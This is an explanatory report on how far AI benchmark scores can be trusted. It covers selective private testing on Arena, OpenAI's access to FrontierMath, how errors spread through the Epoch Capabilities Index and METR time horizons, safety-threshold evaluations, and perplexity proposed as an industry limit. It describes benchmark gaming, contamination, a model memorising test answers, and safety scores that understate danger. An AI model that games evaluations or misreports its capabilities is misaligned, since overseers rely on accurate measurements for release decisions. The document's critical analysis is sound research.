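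*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data covering two million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. The researchers found that some companies tested several unreleased models on Arena under false names, saw the scores, and then decided which model to release. From January to March 2025, they identified 27 such models from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including Arena's separate vision leaderboard brings Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

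Several of the researchers, including the leads, work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and explain that they began the study after Arena seemed to show Cohere's model to voters less often than its rivals' models.

They also tested the effect on Arena itself. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Both scores had margins of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation is about 11 points, which gives a rough idea of how much a company could gain from noise alone:

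| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

Different versions of a model are not equally good, so some of the gain from choosing the best is real. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had looked good enough to release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. A company that releases the higher-scoring version may well be releasing the better model, at least as judged by Arena's voters.

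Developers can also train for that taste. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and compared them on ArenaHard, a test that uses prompts from Arena. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks. Developers whose models appear more often on Arena collect more of this data, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total.

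Meta's high score came from a model that the public could not download. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview quoted by Branford and Kraft that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A table compiled this way reports the best result for each benchmark, so it does not show how any single model performs across all of them.

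### Arena's reply and its new rules

Arena disputed much of the study. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several versions if Arena had room for them. It said large companies submitted more because they built more models. It also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so gains on it may not carry over to human votes.

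Arena's strongest objection is to the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues estimated from a simulation that testing ten versions produces a gain of about 100 points. Arena replied that this number depended on how much the researchers had assumed the versions would differ, rather than on Arena data. The paper is also inconsistent, since another passage gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. That implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, half of what Cohere's experiment suggests, presumably because more votes make each score more precise.

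Arena also noted, correctly, that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. A gap of 17 points or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because chance differences like this inflate the best score among many versions. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies skipped the main objection, that a company could submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

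In its fuller reply, Arena argued that the bias disappears as new votes come in. It does shrink, but how fast depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If a company chooses a model based on 3,000 votes and Arena adds 3,000 new ones, half the bias remains. If Arena counts only the new votes, the bias is gone at once. Either way, the company can announce the first score on launch day, when attention is highest.

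Arena has since changed its rules. It first promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a stricter rule followed on 18 September 2025, giving any model tested anonymously before its release a "preliminary" tag until it had enough new votes. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* also addressed the Llama 4 problem directly by requiring a developer who wanted a score published before a model's full release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models were identical.

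Arena's rules as of October 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer could test, suggesting three at a time. Arena has not adopted either proposal. Readers can see from the tag that a score may fall, but they can't estimate how far without knowing how many versions the developer tested.

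### A benchmark that OpenAI owns

When competitors use the same benchmark, they risk common errors, and one of them may also know more about the benchmark than the others. OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them.

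The public learned about this in stages. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced its o3 model that December, with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI then acknowledged OpenAI's support, but did not disclose that OpenAI could see the problems and solutions until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained publicly that contributing mathematicians had not been properly informed. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised, according to Fortune (2025). The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them never heard this.

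By March 2026, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest.

The held-out problems are better protected in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1–3. OpenAI has seen neither the questions nor the answers for the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. For the 53 in Tiers 1–3, it lacks only the solutions, so it could still work out the answers itself or train its models on the same kinds of mathematics. Branford and Kraft note that OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal, and they conclude that the deal undermines the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking.

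The held-out problems allow a direct check for an unfair advantage. If access to the solutions had raised OpenAI's scores, its models should do worse on the problems whose solutions it lacks:

| Model and problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which found no evidence of overfitting. Epoch AI reported that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences was statistically significant.

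These results make a large advantage on Tier 4 unlikely, but they can't rule out a small one. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which would hide some of the benefit from access. The two Tier 4 comparisons also provide less evidence than two independent tests would, because both models faced the same 48 problems. In Tiers 1–3, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is consistent with either no advantage or a substantial one. All three comparisons used the first version of the benchmark, before Epoch AI corrected its many faulty problems.

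Later scores are more reassuring. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted a Tier 4 score of 98%, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected version. At least 13 of the 20 held-out problems must have survived the correction, so the model probably solved nearly all the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 88% without OpenAI's access to the benchmark, so a model could do very well without whatever help that access gave.

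### Two scores for o3-mini

OpenAI's access also let it run FrontierMath itself, which no other developer could do. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt. OpenAI called this number provisional. When Epoch AI ran the model itself at high effort, it scored 11%.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's run, so it could only suggest explanations. OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power at test time, or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's had 290.

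The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 32% on 180 problems means about 58 correct answers. If Epoch AI's 290 problems included all 180, and o3-mini had failed the other 110, it would still have scored 20%. At least nine points of the gap must then come from the harness, the computing power or luck, and luck is unlikely to account for that much. OpenAI's run apparently let the model reason for much longer than users could.

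The full o3 model showed a similar gap, scoring just over 25% in OpenAI's announcement and about 10% in Epoch AI's test of the released version. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI got the higher score with "aggressive test-time compute settings" and also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. OpenAI also said it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use.

Neither gap is evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers. Both runs may have accurately measured quite different setups. But other companies couldn't run FrontierMath, and Epoch AI didn't have OpenAI's harness, so nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the 32%.

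### Can rivalry correct the errors?

There is a serious case that agreement among developers is stronger evidence than this section has suggested so far. Developers compete, and a company gains if it can show that a rival's lead is false. The MLPerf hardware benchmarks rely on this incentive, since competitors review each other's entries. Cohere's researchers also had a commercial reason to look for problems when they studied Arena, and Arena changed its rules after they published their findings.

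Developers also need accurate scores for their own work. A company that believes an inflated result may keep a training method that doesn't help or release a model that disappoints its customers. Developers sometimes publish evidence against themselves. OpenAI's first SWE-bench audit discredited a benchmark that OpenAI had assembled and showed that the company's own model had memorized some of the answers.

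These are good reasons to doubt that developers are colluding or that most published scores are invented, but weaker reasons to trust a score that everyone shares. The company most eager to expose a faulty benchmark is usually one that is losing on it, so criticism will tend to focus on faults that hurt particular companies rather than those that raise everyone's score.

A company's need for accurate scores is also a stronger reason to trust its internal results than its published ones. Baack and colleagues note that developers probably run more benchmarks than they include in an announcement. A company can rely on private tests to guide its research and still advertise a public score it doubts.

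Public criticism doesn't always change what developers report. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, and estimated that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in that year's release announcements came after the review. However, chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of the questions. If the rest were sound, the faults would affect about 5% of the benchmark, which mattered little while models were still answering most questions incorrectly.

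Agreement between rivals is most convincing when one of them had a reason to report a different score. If Alder re-ran Birch-2 on LabChem and published the same 78% as Birch, readers could be fairly sure that Birch's setup was not unusually generous, because Alder would have preferred a lower number.

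## What happens to errors when scores are used in another calculation?

Benchmark scores often go into other calculations. An index can combine scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, and researchers then use that number to estimate the speed of progress or make forecasts. Depending on the formula, an error in the scores may shrink, grow or show up as a change in something else.

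### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the leading models, and two models released years apart may have no useful benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Google DeepMind paid for the paper and employs two of its five researchers, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product.

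The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve is S-shaped, like the Rasch model used to find faulty items, but it describes whole benchmarks instead of single items. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

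A program estimates C, D and α by finding the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The 2025 paper had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale. Predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

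### Which scores go in?

Epoch AI's index includes self-reported scores. Epoch AI uses its own runs and results from the benchmarks' makers, and adds older benchmarks with scores from developers' model cards and technical reports. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify, but then all its scores count, including those near 0% or 100%.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only their better results. Its own runs and independent leaderboards reduce this bias because they include poor results as well as good ones, but they don't remove the effect of contamination. Epoch AI also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far those models lag behind closed ones.

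In the 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues used a model's highest score when it had several from different setups. This also added a small upward bias, which favours models that people had tested in more ways.

### How far does a five-point error move the estimate?

If a model has only one score, *p*, the formula can be turned around to give its capability:

C = D + ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / α

With a slope of 1, raising the score from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the estimated capability, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in score there corresponds to a large change in estimated capability.

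The index fits many scores together, which can reverse this pattern. Suppose Alder-3 takes two benchmarks with a slope of 1 and known difficulties, and its true scores are 50% on one and 90% on the other. One of the scores is then reported five points too high. The rise in estimated capability depends on the method:

| Error | One benchmark alone | Both, least squares | Both, current ECI method |
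|---|---|---|---|
| 50% becomes 55% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 90% becomes 95% | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Least squares penalizes a five-point error equally anywhere on the curve. Predicting 95% on the easy benchmark would require a much higher capability estimate, which would make the prediction on the hard benchmark much worse. The fit therefore leaves most of the error near the ceiling uncorrected.

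Epoch AI's current index replaces the 2025 paper's least squares with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. The method models scores with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and assumes that they vary less near 0% and 100%. A five-point difference from the expected score is therefore harder to dismiss as noise near the ceiling. If scores near 50% typically vary by 10 points, as the last column of the table assumes, the error near the ceiling matters slightly more than the one in the middle.

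Nearly solved benchmarks hardly affected the result under the original method, but they can affect it noticeably under the current one. If a model is expected to score about 98% on a benchmark, a change from 99% to 100% affects the estimate almost as much as a change from 50% to 55% on a similar benchmark where it was expected to score 50%. On a test with 100 items, one error in the answer key could change the score from 99% to 100%.

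A single error matters less when the estimate uses more scores. With 20 such scores instead of two, an error would move the estimate roughly a tenth as far. But the leading models' estimates can be very close. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, a gap of 0.8 points, and each model's 90% interval is about six points wide. These intervals cover the noise that the method models, but not inflation that affects most of a model's scores.

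### Why can shared inflation disappear?

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Suppose three models take a benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, and then its answers leak to all three developers:

| Capability | Score before the leak | Score after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% |

The scores after the leak are exactly those of an uncontaminated benchmark with a difficulty of 0.5, so the fit lowers the estimated difficulty and leaves the estimated capabilities unchanged. The ranking stays the same, but anyone who uses the estimated difficulty will think the questions were easier than they are.

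If only the middle model had seen the answers, the calculation would treat its 62% as ability. Taken alone, that score would raise the model's estimated capability by 0.5, but its results on other benchmarks would reduce the increase. The benchmark would also look slightly easier, which would slightly lower the estimates for the other two models. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift when new results arrive, even if none of its own scores have changed. A correction such as the one to FrontierMath can have the same effect.

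In practice, a leak is likely to fall between these cases. Models trained after a benchmark is published have more opportunity to see it than earlier ones, so contamination can make progress look faster than it was. Errors in an anchor model's scores affect the whole scale. Suppose GPT-5 is really 2 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the underlying scale, but inflated scores make the gap look like 2.2. The 20 points between their fixed scores of 130 and 150 would then cover 2.2 units instead of 2, and a later model that is truly 1 unit above GPT-5 would get about 157 instead of 160.

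Ho and colleagues tested for inflation by comparing benchmarks that at least one major developer had publicly reported with benchmarks that none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of the leading models' yearly improvement of 0.55 units. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, so this is weak evidence of gaming. The test also can't detect a leak that raises every model's score on a benchmark equally, because the increase appears in the fit as lower benchmark difficulty.

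Further calculations can enlarge whatever error is left. Ho and colleagues related capability to the *time horizon*, a measure from METR based on how long tasks take people, and got

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An error of 0.20 in capability multiplies the predicted horizon by about 2.1. Estimates of how much less computing power developers need each year are also sensitive to their inputs. The central estimate is that the requirement falls by a factor of six a year, but that factor ranges from four to 20 depending on which family of Llama models is used for one number in the formula.

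### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It adapted Epoch AI's code and combined Epoch AI's public data with its own private results. The combined data covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic.

The two halves of the data can share a scale only because a small number of models and benchmarks appear in both. Anthropic calls this link sparse and warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with public ECI values.

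Suppose only two benchmarks connect Anthropic's models to everyone else's, and a favorable harness raises Claude's apparent capability on one of them by 0.4 units. If the two benchmarks count equally, every Claude model moves up by about 0.2 units relative to every rival, however many private benchmarks Anthropic adds. Comparisons among Claude models are safer because the error shifts them all by about the same amount. Even if the scores on the shared benchmarks had no errors, a different set of benchmarks would emphasize different strengths and give the same model a different number.

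Outsiders can reproduce Anthropic's method from public scores, but not its values, because most of the benchmarks are private.

Anthropic uses the index mainly to look for changes in its own rate of progress. It takes the best configuration of each model that advanced its frontier, fits two straight lines to their index values over time, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result for Mythos Preview ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. Most of them were too easy to measure the new model's level precisely, which left wide error bars on the point that determined whether the slope had changed.

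Ho and colleagues had tried a similar method on simulated data, where it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommended using it alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. Anthropic checked its result more extensively. It removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio held, and it repeated the analysis as of each earlier release to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend.

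### METR's time horizon

METR's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model should succeed half the time. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the ECI, but human time replaces estimated difficulty. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

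In version 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, each model attempts 228 tasks several times and either passes or fails each attempt. METR then fits *h* and β to each model's results separately, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

METR treats the human times as fixed inputs and doesn't revise them based on model performance, so errors affect the time horizons differently than they affect the ECI. If a leak helped every model, the estimated difficulty of the tasks would not fall to compensate, and every horizon would get longer. If METR had recorded every human time as twice its true value, every horizon would double.

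### Where the human times come from

METR pays people to attempt the tasks under timed conditions. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and resources as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task length is four hours. If a task has no reliable human time, METR uses an expert's estimate or a time from quality testing.

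Estimates of human completion time are most common for long tasks, which matter most for strong models. In version 1.1, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 had measured human times.

Human times also depend on who is timed. The contractors are new to each problem, so METR compares them to new hires. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR (2026) adds that top engineers would also be faster, and that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25.

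METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But if one person finishes in four hours and two others give up after eight, the recorded time is four hours, although most people evidently need longer.

### How sensitive are the horizons?

METR (2026) estimated the error in its human completion times by comparing several people's times on the same task and by comparing earlier guesses with later measurements. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of the guesses were within a factor of four.

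Errors in recorded task lengths don't simply cancel. Many tasks are recorded as very long partly because someone worked slowly or overestimated the time needed, so strong models get credit for tasks that were really shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard method gave a time horizon of about 12 hours. A rough correction for noise reduced that to seven hours and 38 minutes, though METR stressed that the size of the correction was very uncertain.

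The uncertainty was already large before that correction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Opus 4.6 a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and says she does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval is wide mainly because the model could do most of the tasks, which left few long ones for it to fail.

A faulty test that rejects correct answers to a five-minute task could lengthen a strong model's reported horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Unexpected failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

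METR also had to correct its own calculation. Until March 2026, a penalty meant to keep its curves from getting too steep was strong enough to distort the results. Removing its effect cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, without any new model runs or human completion times.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in human times than the horizons are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a November reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that scales all horizons equally leaves their growth rate unchanged.

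That protection fails if the error depends on task length. If stronger people tended to attempt the harder tasks, METR would have understated the lengths of those tasks relative to the short ones, and the true doubling time would differ from its estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the systems. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if every human time is exactly right, a doubling between two and 30 minutes is weaker evidence of progress than a doubling above 30 minutes.

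### The November revision

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, none of which took more than 30 hours. More runs would not have solved this. Sun, Yu and colleagues proved in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) that a benchmark with no items in some range of difficulty can miss an improvement confined to that range, however many times it is run.

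METR published its latest revision on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

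The longer tasks address the shortage at the top of the scale, but they are the hardest to time because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a task that others have already completed. Long horizons may therefore continue to depend heavily on estimates.

The open-ended tasks need another kind of fixed input. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. No program can check that verdict the way it can check code, so the researchers' judgement serves as the answer key.

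## Can safety limits rest on measurements that companies make of themselves?

AI companies also use evaluation results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework for these decisions. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, explains that a developer with such a framework names dangerous capabilities in advance, plans how and when to test for them, and connects the results to its decisions about development and release. The Forum is an industry body whose members include all three companies.

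OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to give early warning that a model is approaching one. Anthropic argues its case in risk reports, some of which METR reviewed.

### What can a test score settle?

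According to the LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, all three companies justify releases partly by setting an upper limit on the risk. If a model can't do an easy part of a dangerous task, it almost certainly can't do the whole task. Once a model passes a test of the easy part, it may still be unable to do the whole task, but the company needs other evidence to show that. The essay warns that models are passing the tests that could provide such limits, and suggests using unsolved problems instead. Those problems have no answers to leak, though failing to prove a theorem is weak evidence about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

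Benchmark errors have different consequences for a safety limit than for a product launch, because a score that is too low can make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a company sets a danger threshold at 60% on a test that, like the first version of FrontierMath, has faults in 42% of its questions. A model that could solve 90% of the questions if they were sound would score about 52% and stay below the threshold. Contamination would raise the score, which might delay a safe model but would not let a dangerous one pass. The company also has less reason to keep looking for bugs in its harness when a model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities, since it wants a low score there, than when a model scores low on a benchmark for its launch announcement.

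A shared public benchmark can therefore inform a release decision but rarely settle it. Alder-3's 81% on LabChem shows some knowledge of chemistry, but it doesn't measure how much the model would help a novice with a dangerous procedure. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more direct test, in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack with and without the model, and researchers measure how much the model raises the novices' success rate. Such trials cost far more than a benchmark run, and a company can't safely publish all the details.

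The grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Promises to take certain actions if a model has certain capabilities depend on accurate evaluations, and Open Philanthropy warned that evaluations were not on track to be accurate enough.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, partly on the basis of benchmark scores. The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and the code assumes this is true of the provider's own models. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider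 must also not foresee new ways for the new model to cause harm, or know of differences between the models that are likely to increase the risk.

A provider that meets these conditions can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise requires for that risk. Copying a rival's score from its release report would not be enough. But the benchmark condition is weak if models already score near the maximum, because two models can both score 98% even if one is much more capable.

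### A proposal for common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a very different measure for safety limits. It tests how well a model predicts text and has no questions or answer key. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI methods use abilities that come from training a predictor on a very large body of text, so progress in prediction is central to progress in AI.

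OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI systems had reached a specific milestone. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI with him, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

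Pachocki also published OpenAI's own measurements, although they tell competitors how far its training has progressed.

### How loss and perplexity work

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next *token*, a piece of text such as a word or part of one. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards good results on tasks such as writing code. Pretraining loss measures the model after only the first stage.

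To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text of *N* tokens and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is its exponential:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the loss is −ln(0.01) / 4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. On average, the model's uncertainty was about the same as if there were three equally likely tokens to choose from. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

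Stanciuc reports that in OpenAI's data, GPT-3.5 has a value of about 0.99 and the latest models are below 0.8. These are values of the loss, also called log-perplexity. News reports often call them perplexity scores, but perplexity can't be below 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7.

The loss depends on which text the tester uses. Routine computer code is easier to predict than a poem, and a text from the training data is easier still. OpenAI used held-out material from its own codebase. Other companies are unlikely to have trained on this material, but they also can't test their models on it. OpenAI acknowledged that the amount of text was small. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement.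 Mowshowitz thought this possible but unlikely.

The loss also depends on how the model divides the text into tokens. Suppose a second model gives the same text the same overall probability, 0.01, but splits it into eight tokens instead of four. Its loss is −ln(0.01) / 8, or 0.58, half the first model's, although it predicted the text no better. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects to the proposal partly for this reason. A simple remedy is to divide by the number of characters or bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens. If the text has 20 characters, both models have a loss of 0.23 per character.

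OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the change. If it doesn't, the comparison between GPT-4 and later models is unreliable even within one company.

### Why use loss at all?

Loss is attractive mainly because it avoids several faults of benchmarks. The correct answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so there is no expert-written answer key that could be wrong. The test needs no judge model or tools. It also doesn't reach a ceiling, as a test does when models answer every question correctly, although some text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how low the loss can go.

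A developer can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, when it may still be able to prepare for a stronger model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, is mostly about using loss as a limit.

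Loss also has advantages over computing power, which laws in California and New York use to decide which models face special safety rules, with a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the company's most capable at the time, used less than that. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's reply, reports his explanation that most capability growth now comes from better training methods. A limit on computing power would miss those improvements, but many of them lower loss.

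The published values show an acceleration that release announcements did not reveal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in capability scores. The same fall in loss therefore doesn't always mean the same gain in capability, which makes it hard to choose a limit.

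### Anthropic's figures

Kaplan responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. 机器之心 gives the chart's values. Loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude model in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Three unreleased models had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. The last of these, from November, is the strongest model Anthropic uses internally.

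Anthropic's values are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models predict text better. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's private code, so it must have measured its models on something else. The companies may also divide text differently or average over different units. Each curve can show how one company's models have changed, but plotting the curves together would not show which company is ahead.

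Mowshowitz considers self-measurement acceptable to begin with, since the trend within each company matters most. Each developer could promise not to go below a certain value, measured on its own text. That would restrain each company, but nobody could tell whether two companies' limits were equally strict.

### Models with the same loss

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compares loss with the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

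| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The loss values are comparable only within a company. Among OpenAI's models, a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. The index has errors, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large for a few faulty questions to explain.

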